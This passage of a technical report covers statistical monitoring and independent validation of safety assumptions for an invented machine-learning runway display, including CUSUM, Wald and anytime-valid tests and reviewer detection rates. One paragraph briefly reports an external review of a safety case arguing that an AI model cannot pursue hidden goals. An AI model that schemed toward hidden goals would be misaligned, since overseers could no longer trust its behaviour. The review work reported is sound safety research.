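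Monthly windows appear to detect the doubling fastest, but they allow twelve chances a year for a false alarm. For a fairer comparison, the developers can move the alarm levels to 7, 12 and 30 errors for monthly, quarterly and yearly windows, which gives each a false-alarm risk of about 2 percent a year. Detecting the doubling then takes an average of 19 months with monthly windows, 10 with quarterly ones and 12.5 with yearly ones. Monthly windows are now the slowest because a month contains too little evidence for such a strict alarm level.

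Analysts can also act before a window closes. A yearly count that reaches the alarm threshold of 30 in September cannot fall by December, so acting immediately adds no false alarms. If the doubling began in January, acting early reduces the yearly window's average detection time to about nine months.

Existing aviation tools can give many more false alarms. Menzel, Post and colleagues (2014), in *Tools for Continuous Safety Monitoring*, describe a program that plots the rate of reported incidents over time. The user splits the graph into a baseline and an evaluation period, and the program colours a point red if it lies more than one standard deviation above the baseline average. For monthly counts of wrong positions, with the target rate as the baseline, a month would turn red at 3 or more errors. A fleet performing exactly at its target would then have at least one red month in 96 percent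 of years. The colours are therefore useful for deciding where to look but a poor basis for restricting a system. Menzel and colleagues themselves advise against comparing rates without confidence intervals and formal tests.

### When errors come in groups

All these figures assume that errors are independent, which is close to assumption A4, that errors do not cluster at particular airports. If A4 is false, the component might make four errors at the same airport within the same window each time it fails, perhaps because the sun is at a bad angle for a week. The average rate would be unchanged, but the alarms would behave differently.

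| Window and alarm level | False alarm per window | At least one false alarm in a year | Detection per window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month, 5 errors | 6.6 percent | 56 percent | 20 percent |
| Quarter, 10 errors | 13 percent | 43 percent | 46 percent |
| Year, 29 errors | 13 percent | 13 percent | 78 percent |

When errors come in groups of four, false alarms become more common and detection less likely, because 20 errors provide only as much evidence as five independent ones. To bring the yearly false-alarm risk back to about 3 percent, the developers would have to raise the alarm level to 40 errors, and they would then detect the doubling in only 54 percent of years. The 2,995 error-free approaches are also weaker evidence, because two months without errors may simply fall between two groups.

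The developers could count causes instead of errors, so that four errors under the same low sun count once. This would make the statistics valid again, but A2's limit is on wrong positions, so they would have to convert the limit using the average number of errors per cause. They would also need someone to decide which errors share a cause before seeing whether the total crosses the threshold.

### Tests without a fixed window

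Sequential tests update the evidence after every approach, so the developers do not have to choose a window in advance. The oldest is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War. It compares how well two rates explain the data. For *k* errors in *n* approaches, with rates of 1 and 2 per 1,000, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is approximately:

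*L* = *k* × ln(2) − *n* / 1,000

Each error adds 0.69 to *L*, and every 1,000 approaches subtract 1. If the developers accept a 5 percent risk of either mistake, they conclude that the rate is at the limit when *L* reaches ln(19), or 2.94, and at the target when *L* falls to −2.94. On average this takes between 7,000 and 9,000 approaches, or about five months. A fixed sample with the same risks needs about 17,000 approaches.

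Wald's test suits the first months of service, because it answers one question and then stops. If engineers simply kept adding to *L* afterwards, years of good results would push it so far down that a later deterioration would take years to bring it back. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which E. S. Page published in 1954, avoids this with a floor at zero. For the runway system it works as follows:

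1. Start the score at 0.
2. After each approach without a wrong position, subtract 0.001, but never go below 0.
3. After each approach with a wrong position, add 0.69.
4. When the score reaches 4, raise an alarm and investigate.

A wrong position after a long quiet spell takes the score to 0.69. If a second follows 300 approaches later, the score first falls by 0.30 and then rises by 0.69, to about 1.09. If a third comes 900 approaches after the second, the score falls to 0.19 and then rises to 0.88.

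At the target rate, this chart gives a false alarm about once in ten years. At the limit, it detects the doubling after an average of about 8,400 approaches, or five months. The quarterly window with an alarm at 10 errors does slightly worse, with a false alarm every eight years and detection after five and a half months. The gain is modest for a gradual change but larger for a sudden one. If a camera tilts so badly that every position from one aircraft is wrong, the CUSUM chart raises an alarm on the seventh wrong approach, after about five days, provided that the ground truth arrives that quickly.

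A CUSUM chart will raise a false alarm eventually, however well the system performs. Anytime-valid tests limit the chance that this ever happens. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, present such a test as a bet against the claim that the error rate is at most *ε*. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and after *t* approaches has:

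*M*<sub>*t*</sub> = Π (1 + *λ*<sub>*i*</sub> (*z*<sub>*i*</sub> − *ε*)), multiplied over *i* = 1 to *t*

where *z*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 for a wrong position and 0 otherwise, and *λ*<sub>*i*</sub> is the stake, which may depend only on earlier results. If the claim is true, no betting strategy can be expected to make money. Wealth of 1/*δ* therefore counts as evidence against the claim, and the probability of ever reaching it by chance is at most *δ*, no matter how often the engineers look. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* traces this guarantee to a result called Ville's inequality, although its own evaluation still uses simpler thresholds. It also explains why ordinary confidence intervals offer no such protection: they are valid only for a sample size fixed in advance.

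For the runway system, with *ε* at 0.001 and a constant stake of 1, each approach with a wrong position multiplies the wealth by 1.999, and each approach without one multiplies it by 0.999. With *δ* at 5 percent, the alarm is raised when the wealth reaches 20. These multipliers are almost the steps of Wald's test, written as multiplication.

A long good spell also delays the alarm with this method. If the component makes 3.9 errors in its first year, as the tests predict, the wealth falls to about 0.00000003. If its error rate then rises to 2 per 1,000, the alarm comes about two and a half years later on average. The method allows developers to reduce the stake after a long good spell, or they can start a new bet at intervals. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), which describes an anytime-valid monitor for credit-risk models, uses restart methods from research on detecting changes. But each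 new bet adds its own chance of a false alarm, so a developer who restarts every quarter with a 5 percent false-alarm limit loses most of the original guarantee within a few years.

The bet requires the correct answer for every approach. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) extends this kind of monitoring to models that keep adapting in service, and uses the model's uncertainty in place of the missing answers. The monitor raises an alarm when a lower bound on the error in service exceeds an upper bound on the original error. Using uncertainty shortens the wait, but only if it still tracks error after conditions have changed, which is often doubtful.

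Clustering causes trouble here too. Timans and colleagues test whether the risk stays below *ε* at every step, given everything that has happened so far. If errors come in groups of four, the risk is far above *ε* just after the first one, so an alarm may be correct in their sense even when the yearly average is on target. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines a related failure in models that adjust themselves in service, where the scores a monitor relies on can depend on one another and the adjustments can make this worse. The runway model does not adapt, but 600 images from one approach are not independent, so the developers should run these tests on approaches, never on single images.

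### Many metrics and repeated looks

The invented safety case has six assumptions, so it needs at least six metrics. If six independent metrics each have a 3 percent chance of a false alarm every month, the chance of at least one false alarm is 17 percent in any month and 89 percent in a year, and people stop reading the reports after a few false alarms.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the total allowance by the number of tests. It works even when the metrics depend on each other. Checking six metrics every month makes 72 separate tests a year, so keeping the yearly total at 5 percent limits each test to 0.07 percent. The monthly alarm level for A2 then rises to 8 errors, and the developers would need four years on average to notice a doubling. If they check each metric once a year instead, the limit for each test is 0.83 percent. The yearly alarm level for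 A2 is then 32 errors, and they would still detect the doubling in 91 percent of years.

Checking each airport separately is harder. With 40 airports and an average of half an error per airport per year, an alarm set at 5 errors in a year keeps the overall false-alarm risk below 1 percent. An airport with 10 expected errors would trigger the alarm 97 percent of the time. An airport at A4's limit of 2 per 1,000 has only one expected error and would trigger it in fewer than 1 in 200 years. The developers can therefore usually detect an airport at ten times the limit within a year, but they cannot realistically confirm that every airport is within its limit.

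Repeatedly checking a growing total is a slightly different problem, because successive totals share most of their data. Statisticians handle it with alpha spending, which sets a false-alarm risk for the whole study and divides it among the checks. Feng and colleagues allow a 10 percent risk over 4,000 patients and divide it evenly, which gives about 0.125 percentage points per batch of 50 patients. The runway developers might prefer to allocate more of the risk to the first months after an update, when the error rate is most likely to change.

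Anytime-valid tests remove the need to correct for repeated looks at the data, but developers still need to correct for testing several metrics. Timans and colleagues point out that their guarantee holds over time for each test, not across tests run in parallel. A cautious developer with six metrics could raise the alarm level from 20 to 120. At the limit for A2, that adds about 4,600 approaches, or nearly three months, to the average time to detection.

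A false warning takes up a day or two of an engineer's time, while a false action takes guidance away from crews. It therefore makes sense to apply the strict corrections to action thresholds and to let warnings come more often.

### Which design finds a change soonest

The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of period. Feng and colleagues compared seven ways to monitor their hypothetical algorithm for predicting nausea after surgery. They defined three standards that the algorithm should continue to meet:

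- its predictions are right often enough on average
- they are right often enough in each of several groups of patients
- its predicted risks are not more extreme than the true risks for any group

For each of the three standards, they designed one CUSUM chart for patients who receive medication at random and one for ordinary hospital data that corrects for the algorithm's influence on treatment. A seventh chart used ordinary hospital data without any correction.

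Feng and colleagues ran four versions of the simulation, in which the risk of nausea changed for 40 percent of patients after the first 500. The risk rose by 10 or 20 percent, for patients either with or without the medication. The uncorrected chart performed poorly because of bias in who receives which treatment. Charts that checked for over-extreme risks found the change most often, followed by those that checked separate groups, and the gap between the two was wider when the change was small. Charts that checked average accuracy did worst when the change affected medicated patients. Few of the relevant patients received medication, so the correction gave some of those who did very large weights.

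Assigning treatment at random helped less than one might expect. It sped up detection when the change affected medicated patients but slowed it when the change affected unmedicated patients, because more patients went without the medication in ordinary practice, which gave more data about them.

The setup favoured the charts that came out best. Both kinds of group chart split patients into exactly the group that would deteriorate and everyone else, a division that a real hospital would not know in advance. The simulated patients also had only two characteristics. Feng and colleagues call the study limited and expect developers to run a wider set of simulations for their own product. A practical drawback of the third standard is that an alarm may mean only that the model was badly calibrated from the start.

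The developers of the runway system count about four wrong positions a year, but they can measure the sideways error in metres on every approach. If the average error grew from 2 to 4 metres, they could see it within days, long before the count changed. They would still need the count, because a few large errors can occur while the average stays small.

### The maintenance approach that EASA suggests

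For aircraft, EASA suggests meeting SA-03 with candidate certification maintenance requirements (CCMRs). These come from the treatment of hidden faults. For example, a jammed backup valve has no effect until the main valve fails, so the crew and mechanics may not notice it for years. A certification maintenance requirement (CMR) is a scheduled task, set during certification, that limits how long such a fault can remain.

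Candidate certification maintenance requirements (CMRs) come from the safety assessment. According to the FAA's draft advisory circular *Certification Maintenance Requirements*, the applicant should state each candidate's task, its interval, the failure modes it is meant to find, and the dangerous conditions those failures could contribute to. The applicant then proposes which candidates should become CMRs and which a routine maintenance task already covers. Under EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 20*, a candidate should become a CMR if one hidden fault and one further failure would together be catastrophic. Operators may not change a CMR without the authority's approval. The FAA's 2011 circular of the same name, which the draft would replace, is still listed as active.

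Manufacturers introduced these inspections as industry practice before American rules required them. The FAA's final rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024) made them mandatory where the safety assessment identifies a need. One reason the FAA gave was that earlier standards for hidden faults had contributed to accidents and incidents.

The interval follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a fault arises at a constant rate *r*, and mechanics check for it every *T* and repair it at once. If *rT* is small, the fault arises in a share *rT* of the intervals and, when it does, is present for half the interval on average. So:

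average share of time with the fault ≈ *rT* / 2

Just before a check, the probability that the fault is present is *rT*, twice the average. The FAA's guidance on system design and analysis, *AC 25.1309-1B*, accepts a check interval for certain hidden faults if *rT* is at most 1 in 1,000.

A5, the assumption that cameras stay aligned, fits this model well. Suppose each camera goes out of tolerance once in 50 years on average, and every position from a misaligned camera is wrong. With 40 aircraft and 20,000 approaches a year, the expected number of wrong positions from this cause is 20,000 × *rT* / 2.

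| Time between checks | Wrong positions a year from misaligned cameras (invented) |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 200 |
| 1 month | 17 |
| 18 days, where *rT* is 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 week | 4 |

With yearly inspections, the system would give five times as many wrong positions as A2's limit of 40 allows, and with monthly ones it would still use up most of the target. Weekly inspections would burden an airline. The FAA prefers practical and reliable automatic monitoring to periodic checks. The runway system could check its average sideways error against the satellite position after every flight.

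Like a hidden fault, a failed assumption goes unnoticed until someone checks, and the harm grows with the interval between checks. Halving *T* halves the average exposure. Aviation's rules for changing intervals are also worth copying. EASA and the FAA both warn that a series of checks that find nothing may not justify a longer interval. To lengthen one, operators normally need worldwide experience showing that the assumed failure rates were too high, and a new calculation with the revised rates. In the camera example, a year without a misaligned camera in the fleet gives 40 camera-years of evidence. By the rule of three, the developers need 150 such camera-years, or nearly four years, to support even the rate they assumed. A developer who is unsure of *r* should begin with a short interval and lengthen it later, which the FAA's guidance allows.

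The resemblance is weaker for the other assumptions. A mechanic who inspects a camera knows at once whether it is out of tolerance, but a quarterly count with an alarm at 10 errors detects a doubled error rate only 54 percent of the time. If the rate doubles at a random moment, the formula gives an average delay before detection of half a quarter, or six weeks. The actual average is over five months.

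There is usually no constant rate *r* either. Parts fail throughout the year, but an airline introduces a new timetable on a particular date, and the share of haze can change for the whole fleet that week. Records from past years are little help in predicting when this will happen next. Finding the problem also does not end the exposure, since a mechanic can replace a camera but cannot change the weather. An operator can inspect its own valves, but someone has to pool the whole fleet's records to evaluate A2, because a single aircraft has no error rate worth measuring.

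EASA's suggestion is therefore most useful because it gives each check a fixed interval, a stated purpose and an authority that must agree to changes. Developers still need another way to calculate the interval for a statistical metric.

The rules for CMRs let the applicant allow an exceptional short-term extension, for instance by a stated number of flight hours, if something unforeseen prevents a check. Operators may not use these extensions repeatedly as a substitute for good management. A similar rule would help with evaluation periods, since ground truth will sometimes arrive late and, without a rule, people would have to decide case by case under pressure.

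### Seasons, updates and other events

Under A1, at most 5 percent of approaches take place in haze, but the assumption does not specify a period. Suppose the share is 11 percent in each of three winter months and 3 percent in the other nine. The yearly average is 5 percent, so A1 holds over the year even though it fails in each winter month. With a monthly evaluation period and an action threshold of 8 percent, the airline would have to restrict the display every December, even when the weather was normal for the season.

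Yet a yearly average can hide a higher risk in winter. If crews catch only 90 of 100 wrong positions in haze, the rate of undetected errors is about 1.1 per 100,000 approaches over the year but 2.3 in winter, which exceeds the objective of 2. On a similar question, the FAA advises that if a failure matters only in certain phases of flight, the risk should be acceptable in those phases, without averaging over the whole flight. It also advises applicants to assume a probability of 1 for most conditions that an aircraft is designed to meet, unless they have statistically valid data for a lower figure. By that standard, the developers would first have to check whether the display is safe enough in haze, and could rely on the 5 percent only if their weather records were good enough.

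If they keep A1, the developers should compare each month with the usual share for that month. Suppose the airline's new routes quadruple the number of hazy approaches from April onwards. The fleet would have about 200 in April instead of 50, which would be obvious by May, whereas the average share over the previous twelve months would take four months to rise from 5 to 8 percent. The developers should use weather records to set the usual range for each month, because one foggy week affects many approaches, which makes the counts vary more than the Poisson distribution implies.

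Another option for error counts is to look at where errors occur and ignore how many there are. The monitor in *Which Loans, Not How Many* takes each month's total number of defaults as given, so a general rise in defaults does not trigger it. The runway developers could do the same for A4 by checking whether the errors in a month with six, for example, are spread across airports in proportion to traffic. A hazy month would then not look like clustering, as long as the haze affected all airports alike. This adjustment would be a mistake for A2, because A2's limit applies whatever causes the errors.

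Events such as an undetected wrong position, or any change that requires a revised entry in the assumption list, should lead to a review before the period ends. After a model update, the old model's errors are weak evidence of how the new one will perform, so the count of 2,995 error-free approaches has to begin again. A developer that updates its model every month would never complete the count and would have to rely on tests before release.

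When errors prompt a review, analysts should base its conclusion on other data. If three errors at one airport prompt the review and analysts test the airport using those same errors, the result will nearly always look remarkable, because they chose the airport for those errors. They could instead use older recordings from the same runway or the next few hundred approaches.

The runway developers can now fill in the evaluation periods in their assumption list.

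| | Evaluation period (invented) |
|---|---|
| A1, haze is rare | Each month, compared with the usual share for that month |
| A2, positions are rarely wrong | After every approach with a CUSUM chart, and a yearly total |
| A3, someone catches the errors | 299 staged errors in a simulator, repeated when the display or crew procedure changes |
| A4, errors do not cluster | One year for each airport |
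| A5, cameras stay aligned | After every flight |
| A6, the system switches off outside the ODD | One year, with replayed recordings of fog and darkness |

A6 needs the recordings because only about 200 approaches a year fall outside the ODD. On average, a system exactly at its target would stay on during two of them and a system at its limit during four, a difference too small to detect reliably from one year of data.

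## Independent validation of metrics, thresholds and periods

The developers in the invented example chose every metric, threshold and evaluation period themselves, and one bad choice could leave a false assumption unnoticed for years. Before the display enters service, someone else should check that the assumption list is complete enough, that each metric would change if its assumption failed, that each threshold follows from the safety objective, and that each evaluation period leaves enough time to respond.

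Validating the model is separate from validating the metrics, thresholds and periods used to monitor it. The runway model could pass all its tests while a fault in the recorder kept anyone from learning about a tilted camera. The draft aviation standard for machine learning, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, also distinguishes validation, which ensures that the requirements are correct, complete and suitable for their purpose, from verification, which confirms that the product meets them. For a camera alarm, engineers would verify that the software averages the errors correctly and validate the choice of 8 metres as the average that raises the alarm.

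The development process already covers part of this work. EASA wants developers to write requirements for monitoring the ODD, monitoring performance and recording data, and then to validate them in a separate step. But these requirements are for the ML component. A yearly count kept by an analyst is not part of that component, so its threshold could go unreviewed.

A checklist alone is a weak remedy. In *SSA*, a manual for safety assessments in air traffic management, reviewers use a checklist to record whether evidence is available to show that assumptions are satisfied, with a yes or no and a page reference. A reviewer could answer "yes" for the haze assumption because ten years of weather records are on file, without asking how anyone would notice a change in the airline's routes.

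### Another person, team or organisation

"Independent" has different meanings in the main standards.

| Standard | Who may do the checking |
|---|---|
| ARP4754B/ED-79B, aircraft systems | Someone other than the person who wrote the requirement. The reviewer can work for the same company |
| ISO 26262, road vehicles | Depending on the risk, a different person, a team with a different direct superior, or a department or organisation with separate management, resources and authority over release |
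| UL 4600, autonomous products | An assessor who is independent of the development team. The assessor can work for the same company |

ISO 26262 calls these checks confirmation measures and is the most specific of the three about who reports to whom. It requires a separate department or organisation to carry out the overall safety assessment of functions in its highest risk class. ARP4754B also uses "independence" to describe parts of a system that a single error cannot affect together, so anyone who calls a check "independent" needs to explain which meaning they intend.

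None of these definitions requires the checker to have separate data. A reviewer from another company who sees only the developer's recordings will miss whatever the recordings leave out. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (Safety Critical Systems Club, 2022) distinguishes the training and test data that developers use from verification data, which others may use for independent assurance. It allows the two sets to overlap, though overlap weakens the check.

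The systems that EASA would accept first may also receive the least independent scrutiny. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, applied EASA's objectives to a system of their own and found that assurance levels B and C differ mainly in their independence requirements. At level C, the highest that EASA will accept at first, the guidance would not require independent validation for most of the work, so the runway developers would have to choose it themselves.

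### The draft standard ARP6983/ED-324

SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have worked since 2019 on a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026, according to its presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). As of early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in mid-2027.

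The first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in service, and only up to level C. It leaves out human factors, which a separate report, also still a draft, will cover. The standard would therefore help the runway developers with A2, the component's error rate, but hardly with A3, the assumption that someone catches the errors.

The committee's slides describe a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. This works for configuration control because the model does not change after approval. But a "correct" model can become unsafe when conditions change, so a developer who follows the standard would still need the monitoring in EASA's Objective SA-03.

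Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is instead concerned that the draft emphasises the development process over evaluation of the deployed model. The same concern applies to monitoring, because a signed record that someone reviewed a threshold is weaker evidence than a test in which tilting a camera set off the alarm.

### Validating the camera alarm

A5, the assumption that cameras stay aligned, is a good place to start because testers can deliberately make it false. Suppose a camera is out of tolerance if it has turned sideways by 0.2 degrees or more. After every flight, software compares the displayed runway position with the satellite-derived position. It then averages the sideways error at 3 kilometres over the aircraft's last ten approaches and raises an alarm if the average exceeds 8 metres to either side. The validators work through six steps.

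1. **Trace each number to its source.** The developers assumed that a camera goes out of tolerance once in 50 years. The validators find that the figure comes from a supplier's test of the mount on a smaller aircraft, which may vibrate less. If the true figure is once in ten years, the fleet will have four misaligned cameras a year instead of 0.8.

2. **Recompute the limits.** The limit for A5 was one misaligned camera for a month. An aircraft flies about 42 approaches a month, which is already more than the 40 wrong positions a year that A2's limit allows. The fleet also has 3.9 expected errors from other causes, so the validators shorten the limit to 26 days.

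3. **Replay historical data.** The validators run the alarm on a year of recordings from the developer's test aircraft. Few cameras will have slipped in that time, so the replay mainly measures false alarms.

4. **Introduce known violations.** They rotate recorded images by a known angle before the network processes them. Adding an error to the network's output would be easier, but it would not show how the network responds to a tilted image.

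5. **Measure the detection rate and the delay.** The table below gives both.

6. **Run the alarm in shadow.** It processes real flights for a trial period, while nobody relies on it.

The results in the table assume that the sideways error varies from approach to approach with a standard deviation of 6 metres.

| Introduced tilt (invented) | Sideways error at 3 km | Chance that ten tilted approaches average more than 8 metres | Typical approaches before the alarm |
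|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 metres | 1 in 40,000 | |
| 0.1 degrees, within tolerance | 5 metres | 7 percent | |
| 0.2 degrees | 10 metres | 90 percent | 8 |
| 0.3 degrees | 16 metres | Over 99.9 percent | 5 |
| 0.5 degrees | 26 metres | Over 99.9 percent | 3 or 4 |

A camera just out of tolerance would produce about eight wrong positions before the alarm. With 0.8 such cameras a year, that adds about 6 wrong positions to the fleet's total, which A2's target of 20 allows for. With four a year, it adds 32, and the target is no longer realistic. The alarm works well in both cases, so testing it would not have revealed the doubt about the yearly number of such cameras, which the validators traced in the first step.

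The validators also need enough different trials. If the alarm detects all 59 introduced tilts, the validators can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 5 percent of tilts like those. The 59 trials should come from different aircraft, airports and kinds of weather, because 59 rotated copies of one sunny approach provide little more evidence than one copy.

### A new airport, hidden haze and missed errors

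Errors that have nothing to do with the camera can also trigger this alarm. For example, the airline might add an airport where the survey of the runway corners is wrong by 15 metres. An aircraft that made six of its last ten approaches there would have an average error of 9 metres and trigger the alarm, even though its camera is straight.

The developers could prevent this by subtracting the average error of all aircraft at each airport. But if a software update then shifted the calibration of every camera by the same amount, the subtraction would remove that error too, and the alarm would not go off for any aircraft. The validators should therefore introduce three violations: one tilted camera, one wrong survey and one shift that affects every aircraft. They should repeat all three whenever the developers change the calculation.

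Independent validators could test the haze metric by adding hazy approaches to the data for an ordinary month until their share is well above normal for the season. A harder test would use a month in which the images show haze but the airport reports clear air. This would reveal whether anyone acts on low image contrast when the weather reports look normal.

Validators can also use introduced errors to correct a threshold. The action threshold for A2 is 30 wrong positions a year, on the assumption that analysts find all of them. Suppose the validators hide 50 approaches with known wrong positions in the data, and the analysts find 40, or 80%. At that rate, a count of 30 would mean about 37 or 38 actual errors, close to the limit of 40. To act at 30 actual errors, the developers would have to lower the threshold to 24.

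### Running the monitoring in shadow

During a three-month shadow period with the display switched off, the validators would receive the alarms and compare them with inspections. They would also learn whether every approach in the flight log reaches the database and how often an alarm has a harmless cause.

The three-month shadow period provides little evidence of whether the alarm can detect a misaligned camera. The fleet has an average of 0.8 misaligned cameras a year, so there is an 82 percent chance that no camera will slip during the trial, and the validators should expect no detections whether or not the alarm works.

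A blind test can make the trial more useful. A mechanic mounts one camera 0.3 degrees off, with the display still disabled, and does not tell the analysts. The validators measure the time until the airline would have switched the display off in normal service. Suppose the alarm comes after four days, but an engineer then takes 11 more days to read the message, confirm the cause and reach the right person at the airline. The aircraft would have flown about 20 approaches with wrong guidance, half the fleet's yearly limit. In this case the developers should shorten the response, since a better statistical test could save at most four of the 15 days.

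The validators should write down in advance what counts as passing. If they adjust the threshold after seeing the shadow results, they need new flights to test the adjusted one.

### Searching for defeaters

Introduced violations test only the failures that somebody thought of. To find others, reviewers look for defeaters, which are reasons an argument could fail. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for the safety arguments of autonomous systems, distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as an inspection that finds a tilted camera after a month without alarms. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. For example, if mechanics align the cameras with the same satellite data that the alarm uses, an error in those data could cancel out and go undetected. Bloomfield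 and colleagues also suggest building a counter-case, an argument that the claim is wrong.

A defeater is useful only if someone follows it up. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record of the affected claim, the reviewers and their expertise, the event that would trigger the problem, the monitoring and the remaining risk. Such a record could accompany each entry in the assumption list. However, few examples have been published. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) searched two decades of literature and based its seven categories on six safety arguments.

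### The ADIMA case study

Luettig and colleagues applied EASA's objectives and a search for defeaters to ADIMA, a small research system that identifies which light-emitting diodes (LEDs) are connected to an aircraft's electronics. It measures how voltage changes with current. An autoencoder network checks whether the measurements resemble its training data, and a classifier network identifies the LED's colour. ADIMA could control cabin lighting, at level D, or emergency lighting, at level A.

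The team could not provide the independence that EASA asks for at the highest levels, so they divided the work. One person collected the training data, a second the test data and examples of unfamiliar devices, and a third the data on temperature and cable length. The second person also did the analysis and implementation, so the separation was only partial.

Even so, the third person's data exposed a problem, because they included a different type of green LED that behaves electrically like a blue one. The classifier confused the two, and the autoencoder raised no alarm because the measurements looked like those of an ordinary blue LED. Nobody had planned this test. It happened because someone else had collected the parts, which is a good argument for using separate data.

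The study also shows why pass marks should be set before testing. The autoencoder judged 14 percent of new LEDs to be aged and 16.5 percent of aged LEDs to be new. The researchers accepted both results because some new LEDs may have a short life and the aged ones still worked. These reasons are plausible, but the researchers had built the system themselves and gave the reasons after seeing the results. An outside reviewer would want to know which error rate they would have rejected.

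They searched for defeaters and found several that they could not answer. They had no way to show that the ODD was complete, no guidelines for listing the devices that might be connected by mistake, and no metric for whether the test data were sufficient. Any assumption list for a learned component has these weaknesses, and they appeared even in a system with only four colours of LED. There are far more conditions to list for a camera that views the outside world.

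### The BSI use case

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for the British standards body BSI, applies the car industry's standard to the stop-sign detector described earlier. It illustrates one pass through development rather than reporting a company's measured results from using the standard. It ends before the car enters service, but it contains a good example of a threshold that needs validation.

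The system has three safety requirements: the detector must find signs often enough, must not report signs that are absent, and must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. Hawkins combines them in a single metric, mean average precision (mAP), which must be at least 0.90. For position, mAP uses the overlap between the box the network draws and the correct box in the image, not the distance in metres.

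Hawkins rightly says that developers must justify 0.90 against all three requirements. For position, the proposed justification is that any overlap poor enough to violate the mAP requirement also violates the 1.2-metre requirement. This would show that the metric does not give false alarms. A safety argument must show the reverse, that the metric detects every position error of more than 1.2 metres. A detector that finds nearly every sign but places some badly might still score 0.90. The runway developers should check which way each such inference runs in their own safety case.

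The verification is more independent, because people outside the development team created the data. Experts suggested conditions that human drivers find hard, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The chosen model met the required mAP up to a haze level of 0.5, on an artificial scale with no stated equivalent in real visibility.

### How many flaws reviewers find

Independent validation relies on reviewers noticing mistakes, but researchers do not seem to have published a study in which they planted flaws in safety cases and counted how many of them human reviewers found. Surveys describe which methods practitioners use. Of the 19 practitioners in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), 12 had used defeaters and nine had used checklists, but these counts do not show which method finds more flaws.

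Independent validation may give mediocre results. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes reviewers who have to search hundreds of pages for the argument and may comment mainly on presentation. Authors may also assume that reviewers know the system as well as they do.

An outside review can find problems in a safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that an AI model cannot pursue hidden goals. Two of the reviewers each checked every element of one branch of the argument, then criticised the other's work. The review found an incomplete main claim, poorly defined terms, missing justifications and unresolved defeaters. The total number of flaws was unknown, so there is no way to tell how many the reviewers missed.

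The nearest measurements come from other fields. In *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark on scientific peer review, human reviews found 31 percent of the critical flaws in a pooled list, and the best automated reviewer found 64 percent. If safety reviewers each matched the human rate and missed flaws independently, two would find about 52 percent of critical flaws and three about 67 percent. Real reviewers tend to miss the same difficult flaws, so the gain from adding reviewers would be smaller.

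Missing information is harder to spot than wrong information. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) tested a language model on 33 altered descriptions of studies. The model detected 86 to 91 percent of flawed statements but only 45 percent of omissions. The sample was small and the subject was far from aviation, but an assumption missing from the runway list is the same kind of omission.

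Arithmetic is the easiest part of validation to delegate. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), a program that recomputed research claims found all 553 planted faults, while two language-model reviewers with the same evidence found 62 and 58 percent of them. Neither the program nor the models raised a false alarm on 19 correct examples. One of the models had a calculator but rarely used its results. The runway validators should recompute thresholds with software and spend their own time on what it cannot check, such as whether a supplier's vibration test applies to this aircraft.

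### Who pays, who thinks alike and who has the data

An assessor paid by the developer has a reason to be agreeable, especially if the developer will need another assessment next year. Working for a separate company does not remove this reason and may strengthen it, since an outside assessor can lose the contract, unlike an employee in a protected safety department. The airline could choose the assessor instead, and the fee could be fixed regardless of the result. The assessor could also send unresolved defeaters to the aviation authority as well as to the developer. These arrangements would reduce the pressure to be agreeable but not remove it, because the airline also wants the display in service.

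Another remedy is to change the assessor's task. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls the construction of a safety case motivated reasoning, because the people who write one set out to reach a favourable conclusion. It recommends appointing opponents to find gaps in the case. An assessor with this task has failed if the report contains no serious objections, so being paid by the developer is less likely to bias the assessor towards approval.

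Honest assessors may still share the developer's blind spots. Engineers trained on the same standards tend to think of the same hazards, and two computer-vision experts might both forget how a camera mount ages. The runway team would gain more from a mechanic, a line pilot and a weather forecaster than from a second vision expert. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) describes competent external reviewers as a good defence against confirmation bias but notes that their reviews are usually periodic and late. By then the developers may have installed recorders that do not store the data a new metric needs, which makes it easier to explain an objection away than to act on it.

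An assessor's access to data depends partly on contracts. The developer holds the images and the model, but the airline has the flight logs and maintenance records, and airports have the weather reports, so an assessor could calculate the metric for A1 and much of A5 without the developer's help. For A2, the airline could keep a random tenth of the recordings from the shadow period, about 500 approaches, and release them only to the assessor. If the developer will not share the model, the assessor can bring the rotated images to the developer's computers and watch the test run.

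Five hundred approaches are too few to confirm A2, but the assessor can use them to check whether the developer's database has the same approaches, weather and sideways errors as the airline's copy. If it does not, the assessor has reason to doubt every metric computed from the database.

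## What happens when an assumption fails

In its second winter with the runway display, the invented airline opens routes to three more hazy cities. In December, 400 of the fleet's 1,667 approaches (24 percent) take place in haze. The usual share for that month is 11 percent, so A1, the assumption that haze is rare, appears to have failed. The developer and the airline have to decide what to do and how quickly.

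### From the alarm to the correction

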